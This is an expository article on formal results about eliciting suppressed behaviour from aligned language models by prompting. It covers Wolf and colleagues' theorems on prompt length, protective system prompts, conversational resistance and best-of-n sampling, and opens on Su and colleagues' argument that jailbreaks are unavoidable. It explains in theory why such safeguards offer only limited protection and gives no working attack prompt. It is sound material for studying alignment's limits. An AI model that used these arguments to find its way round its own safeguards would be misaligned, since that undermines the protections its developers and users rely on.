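# Can a behaviour that alignment training only makes unlikely always be prompted back? The formal results and their limits

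## Language models as distributions, and what alignment training leaves behind

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. Training on a very large body of text gives a base model, which produces likely continuations of any text it receives, including offensive or dangerous text. Alignment training then turns this into an aligned model by making wanted behaviour more likely and unwanted behaviour less likely. Users have nevertheless found prompts that get aligned models to produce what their developers meant to suppress. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have asked whether this is a defect of particular models or closer to a mathematical necessity. If alignment training leaves an unwanted behaviour with a small but nonzero probability, is there always a prompt that brings it back? *Fundamental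 Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known argument that there is, a theorem that holds under stated assumptions.

### Prompts as conditions on a distribution

In the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a language model is a probability distribution over strings, where a string is a sequence of symbols from a fixed finite set. The symbols of present-day models are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can list the probabilities of all strings, so the model computes them piecemeal. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) write in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

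P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

If the three tokens of a short string have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in their places, the string has probability 0.01.

A prompt is a condition on this distribution. It fixes the opening tokens, and the probability of a response given the prompt, P(response | prompt), is the probability of the prompt followed by the response, divided by the probability of the prompt. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour by choice of prompt alone. A model can be courteous after almost every prompt and abusive after a few, so a low average rate of abuse does not settle how it behaves after the worst prompt, which is the case the theorems cover.

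### Why "nonzero" is automatic

At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a real-number score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets a positive probability, though a token whose score is 20 below the highest gets at most about two in a billion. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, therefore contains every string that its vocabulary can spell.

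Training also pushes probabilities away from zero. The penalty for a word in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues reason that a model limits this penalty by keeping a little probability on every word in every context. They describe its next-word distribution as a weighted sum of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution with a small share. They call this picture idealised, but it shows how small a nonzero probability can be. Suppose the smoothing share is 0.2 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Each word then has a minimum probability, or floor, of about four in a million, and a sentence of twenty words that rests on the floor alone has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. No one will ever see that sentence by sampling. "Nonzero"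 also describes the probability of a behaviour that the model learned from thousands of examples and that alignment training then made rare. That probability may also be very small after ordinary prompts, but it comes from what the model learned and not just from the smoothing floor.

Many systems do set small probabilities to zero after the softmax, when they choose the next token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rules then rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and give the rest probability zero. (Lowering the "temperature", another common setting, sharpens the distribution but sets no probabilities to zero.) *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five open models,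 top-k with k = 50 would have made an average of 8.1 per cent of the tokens in human-written texts unreachable. The average was 8.0 per cent for top-p with p = 0.9 and 3.9 per cent with p = 0.95.

These zeros are real, but they change with the context. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that opens with "Donald". GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation. After "The", top-p sampling from GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand words. Garcés Arias and colleagues stress that whether a token is reachable depends on the model and the decoding rule together. It also depends on the prompt, so a truncation rule that blocks an output after one prompt may not block it after another.

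### Reweighting and removal

The usual form of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of responses they prefer more probable. Training usually also penalises the model for diverging from the base model. In the idealised solution, each response's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a positive factor.

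Multiplying a positive probability by a positive factor never gives zero, so it only reweights the base model's existing behaviours, changing how probable they are without making any of them impossible. Removal means making a behaviour unobtainable under any prompt, because the model never learned it, has lost it, or has its output blocked. This does not require every offending string to have a probability of exactly zero, which the softmax rules out. For example, a model whose training text contained no Basque lacks fluent Basque for practical purposes. It still gives each Basque sentence a positive probability, but no prompt can get it to write the language fluently unless the prompt itself teaches it Basque.

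In everyday usage, people don't distinguish between removing a behaviour and making it rarer. Even Wolf and colleagues introduce alignment as "removing" undesired behaviours, then prove a theorem about what follows when training only makes them rarer.

### Three tools

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a chance of one in 1,000 has log-odds of about −6.9. Log-odds suit arguments about rare behaviour because going from one in a million to one in 1,000 raises them by about as much as going from one in 1,000 to an even chance.

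The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence text provides, on average, that it came from its true source rather than from a given alternative. Suppose one writer is rude in 90 per cent of sentences and polite in the rest, and another has the proportions reversed. The first writer is nine times as likely as the second to write a rude sentence, so each rude sentence counts as ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms), in favour of the first. A polite sentence counts as −2.2. The KL divergence is the average of these values over the sentences the rude writer produces, which is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.8 nats per sentence. Because this average is positive, evidence for the rude writer accumulates over a long text even though some sentences favour the polite one. In general, the divergence depends on whose sentences are averaged,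 and the theorem uses the average over ill-behaved text.

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins these two ideas. Write a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The starting weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. When a prompt arrives, the model's response is again a mixture of the two components' responses, but with new weights. The new odds of the ill-behaved component are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, that is, the probability of the prompt under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊. In log-odds the multiplication becomes an addition. Let α be one in 1,000, and let each sentence of the prompt be ten times as likely under the ill-behaved component, which is worth ln 10, or 2.3 nats:

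| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the ill-behaved component | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 : 999 | −4.6 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 100 : 999 | −2.3 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 1,000 : 999 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 10,000 : 999 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 : 999 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

Three sentences bring the odds to even, and three more make the ill-behaved component almost certain. Lowering α to one in a million helps surprisingly little, because the odds still become even after six sentences instead of three. The same rule reduces the ill-behaved component's weight when sentences are more likely under the well-behaved component.

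The table is plain algebra and would hold for any distribution, since any distribution can be split into two components in endlessly many ways. By itself, it proves nothing about language models. The substantive assumption is the factor of ten. To apply the table to a real model, one has to assume that the model contains an ill-behaved component whose typical sentences keep adding evidence for that component, however long the prompt already is.

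### From personas to a theorem

The idea that a model contains such components predates the theorem by only months. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained on many people's writing has to infer from the context what sort of author probably produced it. He built a toy case, an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unlabelled author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and then sampled new articles from it. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the remaining 36 per cent only with an O-type author. A linear classifier recovered the author's type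 from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network had therefore learned something like a mixture of authors from which context selects. Andreas added that real models do not infer their authors so cleanly.

Nardo (2023) applied the idea to aligned models in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 3 March. Nardo argued that a model's output is a blend of many characters, and that the prompt updates their weights in a roughly Bayesian way. On this account, training a model towards a good character makes the opposite character easier to summon. A villain pretending to be good writes much the same lines as a good character, so good lines never rule out the villain, but a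 single villainous line rules out the good character. Nardo inferred that a long conversation would eventually collapse into the villain.

The inference that a long enough conversation must eventually collapse into villainy is too strong, at least for an exact Bayesian predictor. Suppose the good character and the villain posing as good start at even odds, and the villain drops the pretence in half of its lines. Every good line halves the villain's odds, and the chance that a bad line has appeared never exceeds one half, however long the conversation runs. But someone who writes the prompt need not wait for a collapse, and can supply the villainous lines directly.

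Wolf and colleagues formalised this seven weeks later, in a preprint dated 21 April 2023. They cited both Andreas and Nardo, wrote the model as a weighted sum of personas, and observed that dividing the personas into any two groups yields the two-component mixture above. Their short accompanying summary, *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models*, explains without symbols that prompts "more typical" of the ill-behaved components raise those components' weight.

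Their introduction stated the main result informally, saying that if a model has a finite probability of negative behaviour, some prompt makes it behave negatively "with probability 1". The formal definition in the same preprint is weaker. It gives each sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and requires only that some prompt bring the model's average score as close as one likes to a certain negative level, or below it. If that level is −0.2, a model meets the definition when six sentences in ten score −1 and the other four score +1, so bad behaviour is far from certain. In the revised version of 2024, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues dropped the informal sentence and claimed the result only "within the limits of this framework". They also remarked that top-p sampling does not protect against the prompts in their proof, because those prompts make the whole model converge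 to its ill-behaved component. Truncation then keeps the tokens that are most probable under that component.

Researchers hold four views on this question. Wolf and colleagues argue that making a behaviour rarer is never enough, because some prompt will bring back any behaviour that alignment training leaves in the model. Critics reply that the theorems assume too much about how a model's behaviour divides into components and how those components respond to a prompt. Other theorists argue that alignment training puts a limit on harm if it corrects the model strongly enough at every prompt, not just on average. Some researchers think the size of the behaviour's remaining probability matters more than whether it is zero, because the size determines how long a prompt, or how many attempts, an attacker needs.

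## The case that any behaviour left in the model can be prompted back

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds because it bounds the expected, or average, score of a model's behaviour. It makes the informal idea of personas competing for control of a text precise enough to support a proof. The main theorem gives the length, in sentences, of a prompt that brings the behaviour back, and that length is very short for numbers that seem realistic.

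### Scores and components

The framework assumes that every sentence has a true score, written B, for each kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The same sentence can score well on one behaviour and badly on another. Wolf and colleagues' examples include "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking", which is polite but unhelpful, and a rude but helpful order to see a doctor at once.

A model's score after a prompt s is the average of B over the sentences y that the model might produce next:

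B_P(s) = E[B(y)], with y drawn from P(· | s)

Only the first sentence of the response is scored. Wolf and colleagues note that scoring whole paragraphs instead would change the numerical values of the parameters but not the argument.

A base model learns from many sources of text, some of them toxic, so its distribution is roughly a weighted sum of the sources' distributions. Sorting the sources into an ill-behaved group and a well-behaved group gives the mixture P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component P₋. Average scores combine in the same proportions. If the ill-behaved component averages −0.9, the well-behaved component averages +0.95, and α is one in 1,000, the unprompted model averages about +0.948. That average gives almost no sign that the ill-behaved component exists.

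A prompt can shift the weights only because the equation applies to whole texts, including the prompt. If the model instead answered every prompt by drawing from P₋ with a fixed probability of one in 1,000, no prompt could raise that probability.

### What the components must be like

Since anyone can split any distribution in two, the theorem needs conditions on the pieces. One of them is distinguishability. Draw n sentences from the ill-behaved component and use them as context. Then compare how the two components predict the next sentence, using the KL divergence, and average the result over all such contexts. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if this average exceeds β for every n, including n = 0:

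E[ KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) ] > β, with s a text of n sentences drawn from P₋

The hundredth ill-behaved sentence must still be worth more than β nats on average, even to a reader who has seen the other ninety-nine.

In their first preprint, Wolf and colleagues required a gap of β after every possible prompt, including prompts that neither component would ever produce. The published condition averages over contexts that the ill-behaved component generates, so more models can satisfy it. An appendix relaxes it further by letting the gap shrink in proportion to 1/n^η, where n is the number of sentences in the prompt and η is below 1. The total evidence is then at least βn^(1−η), which still grows without limit, though prompts must be longer. If the gap shrank much faster, say by half with each sentence, the total could never exceed twice the first sentence's contribution, and this argument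 would not show that a prompt can bring back a component whose starting weight is small enough.

The remaining condition is that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. Without this condition, a prompt might select the ill-behaved component but still produce good behaviour. The villain posing as a good character in Nardo's essay fails the condition, because he keeps up the pose after some prompts. But the proof uses the condition only at the prompt it constructs, so a component that behaves badly after that prompt would be enough.

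If a model has a decomposition that meets both conditions with α above zero, Wolf and colleagues call the behaviour "α, β, γ-negatively-distinguishable" in that model. They call a model "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for every ε > 0, some prompt s gives B_P(s) < γ + ε. The person writing the prompt can make the margin of error ε as small as they like by writing a longer one.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

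Theorem 1 connects the two definitions. If a behaviour is α, β, γ-negatively-distinguishable in a model, then the model is γ-prompt-misalignable, and there is a suitable prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences.

The proof adapts an earlier analysis of in-context learning by three of the same authors, and has three steps.

A longer prompt can provide more evidence for P₋ over P₊. For a text s of k sentences drawn from P₋, the log-likelihood ratio ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) is, by the product rule for probabilities, a sum with one term per sentence. Each term compares the two components' predictions for that sentence given the sentences before it. Distinguishability keeps the average of each term above β, so the whole sum averages more than kβ. At least one text of k sentences must therefore have a log-likelihood ratio above kβ. With that text as the prompt, P₊(s)/P₋(s) is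 less than e^(−βk).

**The evidence reweights the mixture.** By Bayes' rule, the ill-behaved component's weight after the prompt is

w = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s)).

The number (1 − α)/α is fixed, but the likelihood ratio multiplying it shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer, so w rises towards 1 however large that number is.

The model's score after the prompt is wB₋(s) + (1 − w)B₊(s), where B₋(s) is the ill-behaved component's score after the same prompt and B₊(s) is the other component's. The model's score therefore differs from B₋(s) by (1 − w) times the difference between the two components' scores. That difference is at most 2, since scores run from −1 to +1, and 1 − w is at most ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s). The model's score is therefore within (2/α) × e^(−βk) of B₋(s). At the length given in the theorem, e^(−βk) equals αε/4, so the gap is at most ε/2. Since B₋(s) is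 at most γ by the badness condition, the model's score is below γ + ε, as the theorem requires.

The length bound has some slack, because ln 2 would suffice in place of ln 4. The badness level γ does not appear in the bound, because the prompt only makes the model behave like its ill-behaved component, and how bad that component is was already fixed.

### Worked lengths

Wolf and colleagues suggest that ln 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, based on experiments on the LLaMA family of open models in which a specially trained model stood in for the ill-behaved component. If ln 1/α is 18, the starting weight is about one in 66 million; if it is 30, the weight is about one in 11 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the other two terms in the bracket add 2.3 and 1.4. The table gives the lengths from Theorem 1, rounded up to whole sentences, for these starting weights and some more extreme ones.

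| Starting weight α | ln 1/α | Sentences at β = 5 | Sentences at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 1,000 | 6.9 | 3 | 1 |
| one in 66 million | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| one in 11 trillion | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 47 | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,303 | 462 | 116 |

A behaviour with a starting weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would in practice never appear in samples from the unprompted model. The theorem still gives a prompt of 12 or 47 sentences that brings it back, if a component with that weight meets the theorem's conditions.

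Attenuation looks weak because the prompt length needed to overcome it grows only logarithmically as the behaviour's starting weight, α, shrinks. Alignment training multiplies α by some small factor once, but a prompter can add as many sentences as they like. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about e^β, which is 148 at β = 5 and nearly 500 million at β = 20. Cutting α by a factor of ten therefore adds only 2.3/β sentences to the prompt, or about half a sentence at β = 5. To double the main term of the length, a developer has to square α. Raising the guaranteed length to 1,000 sentences at β = 5 would require a starting weight of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰.

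Distinguishability has a far stronger effect. Halving β doubles the length, whatever α is. If β were 0.1 instead of 5, a starting weight of one in 66 million would give a length of 217 sentences. If β started at 5 and fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length, the relaxed condition would still guarantee a prompt, but the five sentences would become 19 and the 47 would become about 2,200. The short lengths in the table thus depend on evidence arriving at a steady, high rate, and Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the logarithm to a β that does not decay.

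The change also comes suddenly. Suppose each sentence supplies exactly 5 nats (β) and the starting weight (α) is one in 66 million. After two sentences the ill-behaved component has a weight of about one in 3,000, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that the model was very safe. The weight is about 5 per cent after three sentences, 88 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after five. The paper derives the general shape of this curve for a simplified score that is 1 for a good sentence and 0 for a bad one. The average score falls along a reversed S-shaped curve, with its midpoint near ln(1/α)/β sentences, which is 3.6 in this example.

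### Protective prompts

Developers usually put hidden text before the user's prompt to tell the model how to behave. Wolf and colleagues call this text a preset aligning prompt (s₀). In Theorem 2, they show that s₀ lengthens the prompt a user needs to bring back a behaviour, but only in proportion to the length of s₀.

The result needs more assumptions than Theorem 1. Distinguishability must now hold after any text at all, so long as that text ends in a badly behaved sentence. A badly behaved sentence must always be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, whatever came before it. There must be an upper limit β′ on the average evidence that a well-behaved sentence gives for the well-behaved component. Finally, a number σ must limit how much the evidence fluctuates from text to text: over n sentences, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio has to stay below nσ². For a protective prompt drawn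 from the well-behaved component, the guaranteed length is then, with probability 1 − δ,

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1 sentences,

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the protective prompt.

The added terms track the log-odds of the ill-behaved component. Each protective sentence lowers these log-odds by at most β′ on average before the user writes anything. Each sentence of the user's text raises them by β, so cancelling one protective sentence takes at most β′/β sentences. The square root allows for a protective prompt that lowers the log-odds by more than the average, and δ is the probability that the prompt exceeds this allowance. The final 1 counts a badly behaved sentence that has to come first, because distinguishability now holds only after such a sentence.

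For agreeableness, one of the behaviours they tested, Wolf and colleagues estimate β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35. With a protective prompt of ten sentences and δ = 0.1, the linear term is 15, the square-root term is 3.5 and the opening sentence is 1, so the user needs 19.5 more sentences. With a starting weight of one in 66 million and β = 20, the guaranteed length goes from two sentences to 21. At the upper ends of the ranges they give, where β′/β is 3 and σ/β is 1, the user needs 41 more sentences. The protective prompt adds many more sentences to the guaranteed length than another round of shrinking α would, but its protection is finite, and a user who can write more than the developer is still able to outweigh it.

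The revised preprint by Wolf and colleagues has ln 1/δ in the first bracket of Theorem 2 where the formula above has ln 1/ε. This is a misprint, because the proof sets the target for the likelihood ratio at αε/4, as in Theorem 1, and that gives ln 1/ε. The ICML version has the correct symbol. The misprint doesn't affect the worked example, since ε and δ are both 0.1 there.

Theorem 2 covers only a typical piece of well-behaved text, whereas developers choose their protective prompts with care. A carefully chosen prompt may carry much more evidence per sentence than a typical one, but the total is finite, and dividing it by β gives the number of bad sentences needed to cancel it. The restriction to typical text therefore matters less than the assumption that a bad sentence restores distinguishability after any prefix. If a protective prompt made the model treat all later text as quotation,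 for example, the user's sentences might give no evidence about which component is writing, and Theorem 2 would not apply.

### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the context. If a user asks an aligned model for a racist remark, the model will probably refuse, and its next reply is then conditioned on that well-behaved text. Wolf and colleagues describe this as resistance by the model. A user who opens with too weak a prompt makes the behaviour harder to elicit in later turns.

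Theorem 3 puts a number on the resistance. It keeps the assumptions of Theorem 2 and requires the upper limit β′ to hold in the middle of a conversation too. If the model gives n replies and the i-th is |aᵢ| sentences long, the user needs a total of

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) + Σᵢ [ (β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) ] + n sentences.

Each reply has to be cancelled in the same way as a protective prompt of the same length. The n appears under the root because δ is the allowed chance of failure across all n replies, which leaves δ/n for each.

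If the model gives five replies of three sentences each, with the values for agreeableness and a starting weight of one in 66 million, the user needs an average of 4.5 sentences to cancel each reply, plus 4.3 as an allowance for fluctuation and one opening sentence. The total is about 50 sentences, or roughly ten per turn, whereas a single prompt would have needed two. The bound probably overstates how many sentences the user needs, since it treats every reply as well-behaved text. Once the balance has shifted towards the ill-behaved component, the replies increasingly come from that component and add to the evidence for it.

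In the first preprint, Wolf and colleagues also applied the same reasoning in reverse. They argued that a model misaligned by a prompt will not readily recover, because bringing it back requires inserting well-behaved text about as long as that prompt.

That preprint also treated models with many personas instead of two components. The mathematics is harder because a prompt has to favour one persona over every other at once, so the proof needs a stronger condition, that each new sentence adds evidence on average whatever the earlier sentences contributed. The preprint concluded that evoking a persona that has the unwanted behaviour can take less text than evoking the behaviour directly. The formula of Theorem 1 suggests why. A vivid character is rare in the training text but easy to recognise, and ease of recognition affects the prompt length more than rarity does. For a component with a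 starting weight of one in 66 million and β = 5, a prompt of five sentences is guaranteed to be enough. For a persona that is 1,000 times rarer but has β = 10, three sentences are enough.

### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can also have the model write n responses to each prompt, score them, and show the user only the best. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is a strong alternative to further training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that it comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model. But Wolf and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that best-of-n sampling adds only (ln n)/β to the length of the prompt needed to bring the behaviour back.

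They reason that a bad response reaches the user only if all n responses are bad. When the ill-behaved component has weight w, that happens with probability wⁿ. For a large n this is small unless w is extremely close to 1, but the prompt can bring w that close. If the prompt reduces the odds of the well-behaved component to ε′/n, for some small number ε′, then wⁿ is at least e^(−ε′), which is nearly 1. Reducing those odds by a further factor of n takes (ln n)/β more sentences. For n = 1,000, that adds 1.4 sentences at β = 5 and 0.35 at β = 20, so a developer who generates a thousand responses and discards 999 lengthens the prompt guaranteed to work by a sentence or two at most.

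The proof contains a step that the stated conditions do not justify. It counts every response from the ill-behaved component as bad and treats the winning response as a typical draw from that component, although the best of n draws is better than a typical one. Suppose that, whatever the prompt, the ill-behaved component produces sentences that score −1 six times in ten and +1 four times in ten, so that γ is −0.2. Theorem 1 applies, and a prompt can bring the plain model down to about −0.2. With best-of-five sampling, even when all five responses come from the ill-behaved component, they are all bad only 8 per cent of the time. The winner's average score is then +0.84, and no prompt can bring it below zero. Theorem 4 can therefore be relied on only for components that almost never produce an acceptable sentence, and such sentences must be rarer still as n grows. If one draw in 1,000 is acceptable,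 the best of 1,000 draws is acceptable 63 per cent of the time.

### From one prompt to most samples

Theorem 1 establishes that at least one suitable prompt exists. Taken alone, that is compatible with a single freak text among more possible texts than anyone could search. Theorem 5, which Wolf and colleagues prove in an appendix, rules this out for prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component. If the evidence fluctuates by no more than σ allows, a text drawn at random from P₋ brings the model's score below γ + ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that it is longer than both

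(2/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences.

The proof is the same as before, except that the text is now drawn at random instead of being chosen as the best one. A text drawn from P₋ carries more than β nats per sentence on average, but a particular text may carry less. The total evidence grows in proportion to the length, while its typical fluctuation grows only with the square root of the length, so long texts are more reliable than short ones. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a given variance falls far below its average, shows that beyond the second length a text carries at least half the expected evidence with probability 1 − δ. The first length includes a factor of 2 because the proof relies on only half the expected evidence.

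For β = 20, σ/β = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, with the usual starting weight of one in 66 million, the two lengths are 2.2 and 4.9 sentences. So nine in ten texts of five sentences would work, while the single best text needs about two. Fluctuation can also dominate the second length, which rises to 40 sentences at σ/β = 1, the top of the suggested range. Requiring 99 per cent reliability instead of 90 multiplies it by ten again, though much of this increase comes from an inequality that is pessimistic because it assumes nothing beyond the variance.

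"Most" here means most texts that the ill-behaved component would write, not most texts that users write or most texts of that length. Theorem 5 makes the search easy only for someone who can sample from P₋, and nobody has direct access to a component inside a model. Wolf and colleagues concede this, but reply that any prompt will work if it is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and that samples from a separately trained stand-in worked in their experiments. They also note that all their prompt lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may exist.

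### What follows for alignment training

Wolf and colleagues conclude in their abstract that any alignment process that attenuates an undesired behaviour without removing it "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks". In their formula, the required prompt length grows slowly as α approaches zero and becomes infinite only at α = 0, so their framework counts a behaviour as removed only when α is exactly zero.

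Some of Wolf and colleagues' summaries go further than their theorems. The slides for their conference talk list as a main finding that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a language model whose weights no longer change. The theorems show this only for models with a component that keeps supplying evidence and keeps behaving badly. A positive probability of bad behaviour does not guarantee such a component, and critics have concentrated on this gap.

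The paper describes it as a "silver lining" that a smaller starting weight means a longer prompt, and suggests that limits on prompt length might serve as guardrails "in theory". Theorem 1 alone can't support that, because it guarantees that a prompt of a certain length works but not that shorter ones fail. Relying on a length limit also requires an upper bound on the evidence that any single sentence can supply. The first preprint did assume such a bound, c, for its results on conversations. Under that assumption, an ill-behaved component with starting weight α cannot reach even odds in fewer than about (ln 1/α)/c sentences. If c were 30 nats, that would be eight sentences for a starting weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but for a starting weight of one in 66 million, a single sentence could be enough.

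Wolf and colleagues put more hope in methods that intervene while the model is running, such as representation engineering, in which developers add vectors to the network's internal activity to steer it towards wanted behaviour. The theorems treat the model as a fixed distribution that only the prompt can condition, and these methods break that assumption. Wolf and colleagues do not prove that the methods work, and describe them as at an early stage.

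### The conjecture that training makes bad behaviour easier to evoke

Alignment training may change both α and β in the formula. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers α, as its developers intend, but also raises β. Lowering α lengthens the guaranteed prompt and raising β shortens it, but β has the stronger effect.

Training could raise β by making the well-behaved component more careful, because an offensive sentence in the prompt is then stronger evidence that this component did not write it. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes offensive sentences almost always and the well-behaved component writes one in every 100. An offensive sentence is then about 100 times as probable under the ill-behaved component, a difference of 4.6 nats in log-probability. If training reduces the well-behaved component's rate to one in a million, the difference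 rises to 13.8 nats, three times as much.

The paper estimates β at 1 to 2 for a base model, Llama 2 13B, and about five times higher for the chat version. Suppose the base model has β = 1 and a starting weight α of one in ten. With ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 gives a prompt length of six sentences. If training raises β to 5 and cuts the starting weight to one in 66 million, the guaranteed length drops to five sentences, even though the behaviour is now millions of times rarer in unprompted text. Just to keep the length at six, training would have had to cut the starting weight to about four in a trillion.

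This does not mean that the aligned model is easier to misuse than the base model. The lengths are upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not show that the shortest working prompt is shorter. Wolf and colleagues say that base models take little effort to provoke. In the example above, the base model already misbehaves one time in ten with no prompt, and its length is six sentences only because the theorem requires a score within 0.1 of the ill-behaved component's.

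Wolf and colleagues have also become more cautious about the idea. In April 2023, they listed it among their results under the heading "RLHF can make things worse". They had proved that if the components become more distinguishable, the guaranteed prompt gets shorter. Whether training does make them more distinguishable is an empirical question, and in the published version they call the claim an open conjecture. They suggest that it may explain a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that some unwanted behaviours grew more common with more steps of preference training. Wolf and colleagues' own evidence is the comparison of β in a base model and its chat version for two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

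## Other proofs that aligned models stay vulnerable, from different assumptions

Wolf and colleagues' proofs all assume that a model contains an ill-behaved component that a prompt can favour. Without making this assumption, other researchers also argue that aligned models stay vulnerable. Each of their arguments relies on a different assumption instead, and sometimes that assumption is close to the conclusion.

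### Counting harmful and safe answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split every prompt into a concept and a query. The concept is what the prompt is about, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and the query is the wording that asks for it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept, since that would make it a different request. Su and colleagues call the possible responses explanations, which are whole passages of text, whereas Wolf and colleagues score single sentences. A concept counts as harmful if its explanations are harmful with high probability whatever the query.

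Their first theorem, which is about base models, bounds the average gap between the model's responses to harmful prompts and what the world's text contains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is the gap on the training text plus an error term, divided by the share of training prompts that are harmful. Su and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because they estimate the error term at less than 1, but that term must also be divided by the harmful share. For a model with one billion parameters and ten billion training prompts, which fits their estimates, the error term is about 0.22, so the bound drops below 1 only if more than 22 per cent of the training prompts are harmful. The one figure they cite for that share is 0.2 per cent, though they consider it far too low. The theorem therefore does little to establish that base models reproduce harmful text, although few people doubt that they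 do.

The argument about aligned models is geometric. Suppose a harmful concept has n possible explanations. After a prompt, the model gives each explanation a probability, and these n probabilities define a point in the probability simplex. With three explanations the simplex is a triangle, and each corner stands for a model that always gives the same explanation. Su and colleagues use a threshold p to divide the simplex into two zones. A point is in the harmful zone if the harmful explanations have a total probability of at least p, and in the safety zone otherwise. They want p to be very small, because an attacker who can sample repeatedly needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful explanation.

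The attacker is an "ε-bounded adversary", who can move the output by a distance of at most ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query. (In Wolf and colleagues' theorems, ε was a margin of error in the behaviour score.) Theorem 2, which Su and colleagues title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives a lower bound on the probability that this adversary can get the output into the harmful zone:

1 − M × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))), where a = (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)).

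Here h is the number of harmful explanations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. M measures how densely alignment training packs its models into the part of the simplex that the adversary cannot exploit, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole simplex. (Su and colleagues write γₛ for M.)

Su and colleagues treat alignment training as a process that can produce many different models, and the probability in their result is over those models, not over prompts. A bound of 0.99 would mean that at least 99% of the models have a query that works for the given concept. It does not show how many queries work, how long they are or how hard they are to find.

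### Why the harmful zone is large

Φ(a) approximates the share of the simplex that the harmful zone takes up. If one picks a point of the simplex at random, the h harmful explanations have a total probability of at least p exactly as often as a biased coin, landing heads with probability p, gives at most h − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. The theorem replaces this binomial probability with a normal one, and the term with ε enlarges the zone by the points from which the adversary can get in. With 101 explanations and p = 0.05, the exact shares before this enlargement are:

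| Harmful explanations out of 101 | Share of the simplex in the harmful zone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 11 | 99% |
| 51 | all but about one part in 10³⁸ |

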